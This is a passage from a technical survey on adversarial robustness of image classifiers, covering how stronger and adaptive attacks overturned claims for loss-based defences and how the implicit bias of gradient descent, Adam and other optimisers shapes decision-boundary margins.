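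Croce and Hein therefore built an attack objective that divides the output margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it. They combined it with three other attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and called the set AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 published models without random components, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models.

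One of those models, from Pang and colleagues, had a clean accuracy of 93.52%. Its accuracy was still 89.48% under an attack on its cross-entropy loss, but fell to 0% under the scale-free attack. A second model of theirs kept 43.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy of 80.89% suggests that it had also been adversarially trained.

A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness peculiar to one defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore calls for adaptive attacks, which researchers design knowing exactly how a defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues built such attacks for thirteen published defences and defeated all of them, although nearly all had been published with adaptive tests of their own. They included the Max-Mahalanobis loss to represent defences that replace cross-entropy.

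Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit of Pang and colleagues' classifier was typically near 0 and the others near −200, a gap at which softmax gradients vanish. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped softmax and moved the features directly towards the centre of each wrong class in turn, which brought accuracy below 0.5%. Tramèr and colleagues say the original evaluation had no adaptive attacks, but Pang and colleagues do describe attacks on the centre distances, so an attack's success depended on how thoroughly it searched as well as on whether it was adapted to the defence.

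Label smoothing failed in a similar way. Fu and colleagues noticed that accuracy under PGD rose from 64% to 75% when the attack took twice as many steps of half the size, which is suspicious because a finer search shouldn't weaken a sound attack. An attack that tried 20 varied starting points reduced accuracy to 0.15%. They also tested the smoothed network on images that PGD had altered to fool an ordinary network. It got only 8.15% right, while an adversarially trained network got 85.15% of such images right. This test doesn't use the smoothed network's gradients, so it shows directly that the network misclassifies images close to the originals. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that label smoothing can mask gradients and inflate results even within adversarial training.

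Pairing the logits of clean images did no better. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) concluded that it made adversarial examples harder to find with gradients without making the classifier truly robust.

Xuan and colleagues concede that their high-temperature networks do not resist targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen wrong class. They explain the high scores against untargeted attacks by the fact that no wrong class stands out in the network's output, which leaves the attack without a clear direction. Rounding may also explain much of the result. They trained at a temperature of 100 but attacked at 1. If training reaches the usual probabilities, an output margin of 5 after dividing by the temperature is a margin of 500 before it, and the single-precision arithmetic common in deep learning rounds e^(−500) to zero. This would fit the sudden jump on the ResNet-50,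 from 0.56% at temperature 10 to 91.09% at 30, because single precision can represent e^(−50) but not e^(−150).

The table compares the first figures with those from stronger attacks. Every network in it learned from clean images only.

| Training loss on CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under PGD | Under a stronger attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 8/255 | 74.83% | 0.15% | Fu and colleagues |
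| Max-Mahalanobis centre | 0.031 | 24% | below 0.5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Cross-entropy, ResNet-18 | 2/255 | 8.81% | 2.74% | Hu and colleagues |
| Square loss, ResNet-18 | 2/255 | 30.53% | 4.10% | Hu and colleagues |
| Cross-entropy, Wide ResNet | 2/255 | 1.04% | 0.33% | Hu and colleagues |
| Square loss, Wide ResNet | 2/255 | 37.47% | 5.37% | Hu and colleagues |

Under AutoAttack, the square loss kept advantages of 1.4 and 5 percentage points, which are larger than the variation across the five times Hu and colleagues trained each network. So the choice of loss affects where the boundary ends up, presumably by leading training to a different one of the many classifiers that fit the data. But the effect is small and appears only at a quarter of the usual budget. At 4/255 the square-loss networks classified fewer than one image in a thousand correctly under AutoAttack, and at 8/255 they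 classified none correctly.

### Changing the loss or changing the inputs

Cross-entropy rewards larger logits without limit, its gradients fade at correctly classified points, and it can assign a higher loss to a correct prediction than to an incorrect one. The hinge loss, the square loss and label smoothing each fix at least the first of these problems. But like cross-entropy, they are computed only from a classifier's outputs at clean training points, so they take the same value for every classifier with those outputs.

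Hu and colleagues also used both losses in adversarial training, so we can compare the two kinds of defect using their results. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The AutoAttack figures are for a budget of 8/255, and adversarial training used a seven-step attack.

| | Trained on clean images | Trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.15% clean, 0% under attack | 84.50% clean, 41.88% under attack |
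| Square loss | 95.04% clean, 0% under attack | 84.52% clean, 44.76% under attack |

Changing the loss gains nothing at this budget when training on clean images, and about 3 points when training on attacked ones. Switching from clean to attacked images gains more than 40 points with either loss. These results come from one architecture on one dataset, so the sizes of the effects may not hold in general, but the gap between them is wide. Researchers have continued to work on better losses for adversarial training. For example, *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) replaces cross-entropy with a quadratic function that is never smaller, and reports more robust networks.

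The two classifiers on the line show why the inputs matter. If we move the point at +1 to 0.8 and keep its label, the classifier with its boundary at 0 gives a score of 4 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.018, while the one with its boundary at 0.9 gives a score of −0.26 and a loss of 0.83. The classifiers had the same loss at +1, but at 0.8 their losses differ by a factor of more than forty.

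## Does gradient descent push the boundary away without being asked?

Since many boundaries give the same cross-entropy loss, the one we get depends on the training algorithm. Engineers usually use some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient descent has an implicit bias, which means it favours some of the many solutions that fit the data even though the loss doesn't favour them. For linear classifiers, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns the boundary towards the position farthest from the nearest training points.

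That makes the small margins of ordinary training look more puzzling. But even for linear classifiers, the theorem is weaker than it seems, because it treats the constant b as one more weight, describes the result of extremely long training, and applies only to ℓ2 distance.

### Why the nearest points take over

Take a linear score w·x without a constant, and suppose that some choice of w gets every training example right. Write z_n for the n-th input multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, so that the example's output margin is w·z_n. Soudry and colleagues show that from any starting point, and with small enough steps, the weights after t steps are

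w(t) = ŵ·ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example an output margin of at least 1. This is the solution that a support vector machine finds when the data are separable, and its smallest ℓ2 input margin, 1/‖ŵ‖, is the largest that any boundary through the origin can have. For almost every dataset the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. Since ln t keeps growing, the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ.

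Each step of gradient descent adds to w a sum of the vectors z_n, each multiplied by a positive number, the size of the loss's slope at that example. If some vector w* separates the data, then w*·z_n is positive for every n, so every step increases w·w*. No finite w makes the gradient zero, and the length of w grows without limit.

We can write w as g·u, where u has length one and g is the length of w. Example n lies at distance d_n = u·z_n from the boundary, and for large g the slope of the loss there is about e^(−g·d_n). An example at distance 1 therefore contributes e^g times as much as one at distance 2, which is about 150 times as much at g = 5 and 22,000 times at g = 10. As g grows, the updates come almost entirely from the nearest examples, the support vectors. The starting weights and the early updates become negligible, so u ends up as a sum of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients.

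No other direction gives a larger margin than such a sum. Let γ be the distance of the support vectors from the boundary, and scale their weights to add up to 1. Their weighted average p then points along u and has length γ, because p·u is an average of values that all equal γ. For any other unit vector v, the smallest v·z_n is at most the weighted average of v·z_n over the support vectors. That average is p·v = γ(u·v), which never exceeds γ.

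The same exponential that makes the nearest points dominate also makes the process slow. If m is the output margin of the nearest point, each step raises m by roughly a constant times e^(−m), which raises e^m by roughly a constant. After t steps, e^m is therefore proportional to t, and m grows like ln t. With a constant of 1, it takes about 150 steps to reach an output margin of 5, 22,000 to reach 10, and 485 million to reach 20. The remainder ρ(t) hardly changes, so its distortion of the direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. Halving the distortion requires squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t, so training can look finished long before the boundary has settled.

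Cross-entropy's fading gradients thus help widen the margin, because they leave the nearest points with the most influence on the boundary. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied how the outcome depends on the tail of the loss, meaning how quickly it levels off. According to Soudry and colleagues, losses that level off only polynomially do not lead to the maximum margin.

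With several classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the weights with the smallest total Σ‖w_k‖² that give each correct class a lead of at least 1. This is close to maximising the input margin, but not identical, because an adversary's distance to class j depends on ‖w_y − w_j‖ for that pair alone. Minimising the total does not guarantee the smallest possible difference for the most exposed pair.

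Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the norm of the last layer's weights doubled. The error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because larger logits increase the loss on images the network still misclassifies. These results fit the theory, but the experiment measured clean error, not distance to the boundary. Mickisch and colleagues measured that distance in networks and found that it shrank during most of training. For multi-layer networks, the theorem applies only in special cases, such as training a single layer whose ReLU units have stopped switching on and off.

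### A penalty on the constant term

The theorem covers only boundaries through the origin. To include the constant b, one appends a 1 to every input and treats b as the weight of the new coordinate. Gradient descent then finds the largest margin in the enlarged space. This minimises ‖w‖² + b², while the true maximum-margin boundary minimises ‖w‖² alone. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (Nar, Ocal and colleagues, 2019) argues that this difference can make the margin much smaller than the maximum.

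Two training points, (11, 1) with label +1 and (9, 1) with label −1, differ only in the first coordinate. The vertical line x₁ = 10 lies at distance 1 from both. Representing this line with w = (1, 0) and b = −10 gives both points an output margin of 1, with a squared parameter norm ‖w‖² + b² of 101.

Another solution has a smaller squared norm. The second coordinate and the appended one both equal 1 at both points, so at the minimum they share the same weight c. The two conditions are 11w₁ + 2c ≥ 1 and 9w₁ + 2c ≤ −1. Subtracting the second from the first gives w₁ ≥ 1, and any value above 1 would force c further from zero. At w₁ = 1, the conditions require c = −5. Gradient descent therefore approaches the direction of w = (1, −5), b = −5, for which w₁² + w₂² + b² = 51.

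The new boundary, x₁ − 5x₂ − 5 = 0, still passes through (10, 1), midway between the points, but it is now closer to horizontal than vertical. Its distance from each point is 1/√26, or about 0.196, although a distance of 1 was possible. An adversary can move (11, 1) onto the boundary at about (10.96, 1.19), almost entirely by changing x₂, which is the same for both classes.

Nar and colleagues generalise this. Suppose that in certain perpendicular directions all training points, of both classes, have the same coordinates Δ_1, Δ_2 and so on. Let γ be the best possible margin and B the constant that gradient descent arrives at, scaled so that the closest scores of the two classes differ by 2. Then

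input margin ≤ 1 / √(1/γ² + B²·ΣΔ_k²).

In the example, γ = 1, B = −5 and the only shared coordinate is Δ = 1, so the bound gives 1/√26, or about 0.20. They conclude that the margin will probably get worse as the data fill fewer dimensions, because the sum gains terms. But B depends on the same sum. If the shared coordinate is 10 instead of 1, B changes from −5 to −0.099 and the margin rises to 0.71. The table shows how much the margin depends on such details.

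| Variation on the example | Limit of w | b | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | (1, −5) | −5 | 0.196 |
| Second coordinate 10 at both points | (1, −0.99) | −0.099 | 0.71 |
| 10 appended to each input instead of 1 | (1, −0.099) | −9.9 | 0.995 |
| Mean subtracted from the points | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Third point (−20, −2) with label −1 | (1, −5) | −5 | 0.196 |

Appending 10 instead of 1 has the same effect as giving b a learning rate 100 times that of the other weights. This almost removes the problem without changing the loss.

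Subtracting the mean removes it completely in the two-point case, and Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, recommend this as one way to deal with the constant. It does not always work. Nar and Sastry (2019), in *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks*, had already pointed out that what matters is the offset of the support vectors, not of the whole dataset, and that nobody knows which points are the support vectors until training is over. In the last row of the table, for example, the three points already have mean zero, so centring changes nothing, and the third point is too far from the boundary to affect it.

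Nar and Sastry also complain, wrongly, that Soudry and colleagues never mentioned the distinction between the two margins. Soudry and colleagues (2018) had set out both minimisation problems side by side in the journal version of their paper a year earlier, though they did not discuss how much smaller the margin could become.

### Training on differences

The remedy that Nar and colleagues propose, differential training, removes the shared coordinates by subtraction. It applies the logistic loss to every pair consisting of one point x_i from the first class and one point y_j from the second:

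Σ_i Σ_j log(1 + exp(−w·(x_i − y_j))).

The constant b drops out, so we set it afterwards, halfway between the closest scores of the two classes. In the example the only difference is (2, 0), so w grows along the first axis, b becomes −10 times w₁, and the margin is 1. Nar and colleagues prove that for separable data gradient descent on this loss always approaches the true maximum-margin direction. The drawback is the number of pairs, which reaches 25 million with 5,000 images in each class, although in their experiments a few per cent of the pairs were enough for comparable test accuracy.

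The linear theory can be applied to a network by treating the outputs of its second-to-last layer as the inputs of a linear classifier. These features often occupy few dimensions. In one four-layer convolutional network trained with momentum, a variant of gradient descent, the features lay in a two-dimensional plane inside an 84-dimensional space. With the Adam optimiser or with batch normalisation, about 20 dimensions held almost all the variation. Centring the images would not centre these features, because ReLU outputs are never negative.

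A small margin between features does not imply a small margin between images, and this difference also undermines the remedy. When Nar and colleagues applied the pairwise logistic loss to a network, it failed to produce a large margin in the input space. They attribute this to the layers before the last one, whose Lipschitz constant the loss does not constrain. They therefore switched to a squared version, which trains the scores of each pair to differ by exactly 1, but the theorem about the maximum margin does not cover this version.

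They tested it on the plane and horse images in CIFAR-10 with a four-layer network. Accuracy on unaltered test images was 94.65%, compared with 93.65% with cross-entropy. Under a PGD attack, the network kept far more of its accuracy than the cross-entropy network, and it was almost equally accurate on altered training and test images. It had a similar advantage under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error.

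These results are hard to attribute to the constant term because the new loss differs from cross-entropy in using both pairs and squares, and the comparison does not separate their effects. The experiment covers one pair of classes and two off-the-shelf attacks, and this kind of evaluation later proved misleading for several other replacements for cross-entropy. In their follow-up, Nar and Sastry trained a four-layer network on planes and horses with ordinary squared error and with cross-entropy. Neither loss gave large margins on test images, so using squares without pairs was not enough there.

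Nar and colleagues write that poor margins are "not peculiar to the cross-entropy loss" and expect other well-known losses to produce them too. When features fill only a few dimensions, any loss computed from them leaves the weights in the remaining directions unconstrained, and gradient descent may push those weights anywhere.

### How long the boundary takes to settle

The logarithmic delay is not confined to linear classifiers. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved it for a network with two ReLU units and a single input, trained on the points −1 and +1 with labels −1 and +1. Its score is

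max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂),

and gradient descent adjusts the four numbers w₁, b₁, w₂ and b₂. They use the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves like the logistic loss once the output margin m is large. The best boundary is at 0, where the input margin is 1, and gradient descent does approach it.

After the network has classified both points correctly, each unit soon responds to only one of them, the first to +1 and the second to −1. From then on every step changes w₁ and b₁ by the same amount, so the difference w₁ − b₁ stays fixed. In the same way w₂ + b₂ stays fixed. The boundary lies at

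x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant D, which is half the initial value of w₁ − b₁ + w₂ + b₂. The denominator grows without limit, but only like ln t, for the same reason as in the linear case. The boundary therefore approaches 0 at a rate of D/ln t. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that the gap to the best margin shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t for almost every starting point at which the network already classifies both points correctly.

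We can use their update rules to estimate roughly how many training steps this takes. Suppose the weights start at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 with b₁ = b₂ = 0, so that D = 1, and the step size is 0.05.

| Training steps | Position of the boundary | Input margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 1 million | 0.078 | 0.92 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 7 × 10⁴³ | 0.01 | 0.99 |

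The boundary starts in the best place only because both constants are zero. The unequal weights then push it away within about a thousand steps, and it moves back over the rest of training. For comparison, 200 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128 take about 78,000 steps. Unequal weights of this size are not rare. Smorodinsky and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from a standard random start. The network learned both points in 2,368 of them, and about a tenth of these had a D of size 1 or more.

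They describe the rate as prohibitively slow, which is true for reaching the exact optimum, but the example loses at most 14% of its margin. For a common type of start, they prove the bound x* ≥ 1/(25 + 5·ln(1 + 4ηt)), where η is the step size. The bound applies from step 7/η onwards. At that step it guarantees that at least 2.4% of the margin is lost, and the guaranteed minimum shrinks afterwards. This delay does not explain boundaries that lie at a small fraction of the possible distance. They argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because the same two-unit dynamics can arise inside them. That argument does not establish whether the delay removes a larger share of the margin in those networks. Wider networks can also converge towards a boundary that is not robust even in the limit.

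Faster algorithms exist for linear classifiers. Smorodinsky and colleagues note that dividing each gradient by the current loss, which keeps the steps from shrinking, reduces the gap in proportion to 1/t, so halving it takes only twice as many steps. In a network, such large steps can overshoot, or make a ReLU unit output zero for every training point and stop learning.

### Which distance the optimiser enlarges

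Even a perfectly converged linear classifier has the largest margin in only one norm, and the adversary may use another. Faghri and colleagues work out which optimizer leads to which norm. Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss most for a given ℓ2 length. If the step is measured in the ℓ∞ norm instead, the best step moves every weight by the same amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, which is sign gradient descent. With the ℓ1 norm, the best step changes only the weight with the largest gradient, which is coordinate descent.

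On separable data with the exponential loss and no constant term, sign gradient descent, gradient descent and coordinate descent each end up maximising the smallest output margin divided by a norm of the weights. The norm is ℓ∞ for sign gradient descent, ℓ2 for gradient descent and ℓ1 for coordinate descent. By the input-margin formula, this ratio is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, measured in the dual norm. Sign gradient descent therefore gives the best protection against an ℓ1 adversary, gradient descent against an ℓ2 one, and coordinate descent against an ℓ∞ one.

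The choice can matter a great deal in high dimensions. Suppose the inputs have 1,001 coordinates and there are two training points. The positive point has a first coordinate of 1 and 0.1 everywhere else, and the negative point is the same with every sign reversed. The input margins in the limit are as follows.

| Algorithm | Limiting weights, up to scale | ℓ1 margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
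| Sign gradient descent | 1 on every coordinate | 101 | 3.19 | 0.10 |
| Gradient descent | 1 on the first, 0.1 on the others | 11 | 3.32 | 0.11 |
| Coordinate descent | 1 on the first, 0 on the others | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Gradient descent finds the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin, as the theorem requires. But that classifier relies on a thousand weak coordinates, and an adversary who can change each coordinate by slightly more than 0.11 can reverse them all at once. Coordinate descent ignores the weak coordinates and withstands any change below 1 per coordinate. Against an ℓ1 adversary, gradient descent is the more robust of the two.

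Faghri and colleagues confirmed the pattern on synthetic separable data with more dimensions than examples. Against each adversary, the classifier trained with the matching algorithm withstood the largest perturbations, and the differences grew with the ratio of dimensions to examples. A very small penalty on the matching norm of the weights had the same effect as the choice of algorithm. They conclude that linear models are not inherently fragile, since the right training can make them as robust as the data allow. However, this guarantee covers only the training points.

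Most current networks are trained with optimisers other than plain gradient descent, such as Adam. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients, so its steps resemble those of sign gradient descent. In an example from Soudry and colleagues, Adam had not reached the ℓ2 maximum-margin boundary after two million passes through the data. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) summarises later work showing that Adam maximises the margin relative to the ℓ∞ norm of the weights if one leaves out its stability constant, a small number that prevents division by zero. By the duality rule, that margin corresponds to robustness against ℓ1 attacks, rather than the ℓ∞ attacks that image classifiers are usually tested against.

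With the constant included, Adam should eventually behave like gradient descent, because the gradients become tiny compared with the constant. But *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) shows that when Adam's steps on the full dataset already resemble those of gradient descent, its classifier is still close to the maximum-margin classifier for the ℓ∞ norm of the weights. Batch size can also affect which classifier Adam converges to. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier when it processes one example at a time, while Signum, a version of sign gradient descent with momentum, remains biased toward the ℓ∞ maximum-margin classifier at any batch size.

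Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts each step so that all its singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main axes, are equal. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) analyses it for linear classifiers with several classes. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) reports that Muon maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm, the largest singular value, if it makes this adjustment exactly, and studies when it loses this bias. For inputs that are matrices, the matching adversary is limited by the sum of the singular values of its change to the input, which is not one of the usual threat models. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends such results to a class of networks, again with margins relative to norms of the weights. So in the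 linear theory, none of these popular optimisers is biased towards the boundary that is best against an ℓ∞ adversary.

The network's design can change the norm even if the optimiser stays the same. Faghri and colleagues consider a convolutional network with two layers and no ReLU units. It can compute only linear functions of its input, so it can represent the same boundaries as a plain linear classifier. Yet for almost every separable dataset, gradient descent on its weights approaches a different boundary from the plain classifier's. The network's boundary is the most robust one against changes whose Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the waves that make up the change, all stay below a limit. Both models learn by gradient descent on the same kind of loss, but their boundaries differ because gradient descent measures length in the weights, and the two models turn weights into boundaries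 in different ways.

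## Why can a large margin measured in weights go with a small margin in inputs?

Gradient descent also increases the normalised margin of networks with hidden layers, but for these networks that margin isn't a distance in input space. For certain kinds of data, theorists have proved that every network that gradient descent can converge to has a decision boundary close to the data, even though a network with a distant boundary exists.

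### Where gradient descent ends up

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can have bias terms in its hidden units and still be homogeneous, with L = 2, if those terms count as weights.

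Their result applies once the total training loss falls below a threshold (ln 2 for the logistic loss) that guarantees every training example is classified correctly. From then on, under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls. For the exponential loss, the smoothed margin is log(1/loss) divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of all the weights. If θ grew longer without changing direction, log(1/loss) would grow at least as fast as ‖θ‖^L, so the ratio would not fall. Any change in direction lowers the loss further and raises the ratio.

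Lyu and Li also describe where the direction of the weights can end up, and Ji and Telgarsky showed in *Directional Convergence and Alignment in Deep Learning* (2020) that it does settle. The limit is the direction of a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to every training example having an output margin of at least 1.

Solving this problem is the same as maximising the normalised margin. Its stationary points are called Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points. At a KKT point, every output margin is at least 1, and θ is a sum of the gradients of the output margins, each multiplied by a coefficient λ_i ≥ 0. The coefficient is zero for every example whose output margin exceeds 1. This means that, to first order, no small change in the weights reduces their norm without pushing some example's output margin below 1.

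For a linear classifier, only the maximum-margin solution meets these conditions. A network can have several KKT points, some much worse than others, because its output margins are not linear in the weights. One example is a small network without ReLU units whose score is u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, trained on the single point (2, 1) with label +1. The table compares three boundaries, each using the shortest weight vector that produces it with an output margin of 1.

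| Boundary | ‖θ‖² | Normalised margin | ℓ2 input margin | KKT point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes, the optimum |
| 2x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 2.24 | No |
| x₂ = 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |

Training that starts with u₁ = v₁ = 0 ends at the last boundary, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so both stay at zero. The boundary farthest from the point is not a KKT point, so even the optimum has a slightly smaller input margin than the largest possible.

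### One unit for each training input

The loss is small in that example, but Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, found data for which it is large. They consider m training inputs in d dimensions, each of length √d and nearly orthogonal to the others. Two exactly orthogonal inputs of this length are √(2d) apart, so a boundary between them can lie far from both.

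They first build a robust network by hand, with one hidden ReLU unit for each training input. If the inputs are exactly orthogonal, unit j has incoming weights 2x_j/d, a constant of −1 and an outgoing weight equal to the label y_j. Before the ReLU is applied, the unit's value is 2 − 1 = 1 on x_j and −1 on every other training input. Because its incoming weights have length 2/√d, a change to x_j shorter than √d/2 can't switch the unit off or any other unit on. In 10,000 dimensions, that distance is 50. If the inputs are only roughly orthogonal, with inner products of up to c·d for some c below 1, the proof still guarantees a distance of (1 − c)√d/4.

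Gradient flow can't reach the hand-built network. Vardi and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network with one hidden layer is a KKT point, there is a single vector z that flips its prediction on every training example when subtracted from the positive examples and added to the negative ones. If each class makes up a fixed share of the data, the length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m). With m proportional to d and exactly orthogonal inputs, this length stays bounded as d grows, while the hand-built network's predictions stay the same under changes whose length grows like √d.

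The theorem holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights, provided training reaches a small enough loss. The vector z is a multiple of Σ y_i x_i, which depends only on the training data, so the same change fools every network that gradient flow might converge to. This matches observations that one perturbation can fool a trained network on many images and that a perturbation found on one network often fools another.

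### Why every stationary network is fragile

Under the KKT conditions, a hidden unit's incoming weights must be a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient. The sum can include only inputs that switch the unit on or put it exactly at its threshold. The coefficient is positive if the input's label agrees with the sign of the unit's outgoing weight, and negative otherwise. The unit's constant must be the sum of the same coefficients. So a unit with incoming weights 2x_j/d would need a constant of +2/d, but in the robust network the constant is −1, which keeps the unit off for other inputs.

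Subtracting a small multiple η of Σ y_i x_i from a positive example reduces the input to the units with positive outgoing weights, or leaves it unchanged, so they can't raise the score. It increases the input to the units with negative outgoing weights. Their constants can't hold them far below zero, so they soon switch on and lower the score.

A rough calculation for orthogonal inputs, half of them in each class, gives the size of the change. If the outgoing weights have size 1, each negative example scores −1 when its coefficients add up to about 1/d over the negative units. Subtracting η·Σ y_i x_i then raises the total input to these units by about η·d·(m/2)·(1/d) = ηm/2. The score has to fall by 2, from 1 to −1, so η is about 4/m. The vector Σ y_i x_i has length √(md), so the change has length about 4√(d/m).

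The proof requires the number of training inputs, m, to be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where d is the input dimension and p is the largest inner product between two training inputs, ignoring signs. In 10,000 dimensions this allows 3,333 exactly orthogonal inputs, but only about a dozen inputs with random directions. A second version of the theorem applies the limit only to the examples with the smallest output margin, so the whole dataset can be much larger, but the number of these examples is known only after training.

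Experiments suggest that the limit comes from the proof. Vardi and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on random inputs in d dimensions, with d between 100 and 1,000, using up to d^1.5 examples (about 31,600 at d = 1,000). Moving an input in the predicted direction still changed the network's classification for every example within 10% of the smallest output margin, a group that included at least 92% of the examples. The change needed was much shorter than √d, and with as many examples as dimensions, its length hardly varied between 100 and 8,000 hidden units. However, the labels were random, so there was nothing to learn beyond the training set. The hand-built network also needs one unit per example, so on the largest datasets it would have been far wider than the networks they trained.

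### From training inputs to clusters

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to inputs drawn from k clusters. Each cluster has a label and a centre of length √d, and the centres are nearly orthogonal. Each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise. The training set can be much larger than the dimension, as long as it contains examples from every cluster.

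They prove that every KKT network with one hidden layer of ReLU units classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but that a single vector, of length at most a constant times √(d/k), changes the answer on almost all of them. A network with one unit per cluster is just as accurate and tolerates changes of length up to √d/8. When the clusters are tight, the nearest-neighbour rule tolerates changes of the same size, up to a constant factor. In this setting, the implicit bias that prevents harmful overfitting also leaves the decision boundary close to most inputs.

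To explain the mechanism, Frei and colleagues use a linear classifier that adds up all the centres, each multiplied by its label. Suppose there are 100 exactly orthogonal centres in 10,000 dimensions, 50 in each class. Each centre has length 100, and any two are about 141 apart. The classifier's score is

s(x) = (1/10,000)·Σ y_q μ_q·x,

where μ_q is the q-th centre and y_q its label. The score at each centre is +1 or −1, as it should be. The weight vector has length √(100/10,000) = 0.1, so the boundary is only 10 away from every centre.

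An input at a positive centre has a component of 100 along that centre and 0 along each of the other 99. The adversary changes each of the 100 components by 1 in the direction that hurts the correct class, for a total change of length √100 = 10. This leaves 99 units of evidence for the correct class and creates 99 units against it, so the score is zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate is ten times as long, but it shifts the score by only about 0.1.

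A network with one unit per cluster can ignore the small components along the other centres. The general proof by Vardi and colleagues guarantees that such a network's classification here stays the same when an input moves by a distance of up to 25. Because the centres are exactly orthogonal, it actually stays the same up to 50.

The table compares how large the weights have to be in three hand-built networks that all give each centre an output margin of 1. The first has one unit per class, whose incoming weights are the sum of that class's centres divided by 10,000. We balance incoming and outgoing weights to minimise ‖θ‖².

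| Network | ‖θ‖² | Normalised margin | ℓ2 input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per class | 0.28 | 3.5 | 10 |
| One unit per cluster, no constants | 2 | 0.5 | 14 |
| One unit per cluster, with constants that keep it off elsewhere | 200 | 0.005 | 50 |

Ranking the networks by normalised margin reverses their ranking by input margin. Adding centres together keeps the weight norm low because one unit covers fifty clusters, while the constants of the most robust network add a lot to its norm. These networks illustrate the theorem but are not exactly the ones it describes, since a KKT network must also satisfy the condition on its constants.

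Asymptotic theorems like this one can require very high dimensions. For two clusters with exactly orthogonal centres and noise of standard deviation 1, the condition that Frei and colleagues use holds only in at least about 1.4 million dimensions. Less noise makes the condition easier to meet. The condition also makes the data linearly separable with high probability, although Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters, where no linear classifier would work.

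### Does training really average the clusters?

A theorem about KKT points describes the limit of training, which gradient descent approaches only logarithmically. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, instead follow gradient descent step by step for a finite time. They assume exactly orthogonal cluster centres, very small starting weights and fixed outgoing weights. They prove that the incoming weights of every positive unit approach the same multiple of the sum of all the positive centres, and that the same holds for the negative units and the negative centres. The network becomes almost perfectly accurate on clean inputs, but a change of order √(d/k) can flip its prediction on almost every input.

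This proves, for their setting, a conjecture from Min and Vidal's *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024). The proof requires d to be at least of order k^10. For ten clusters, that is ten billion, up to a constant. But averaging appeared in a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions, so the requirement probably comes from the proof technique.

If averaging causes the fragility, labels that distinguish the clusters should help. Li and colleagues train a network to predict the cluster of each input, then add up the cluster probabilities within each class to get a two-class prediction. They prove that each unit lines up with a single cluster centre and that the classifier withstands input changes of order √d, the best possible up to a constant factor.

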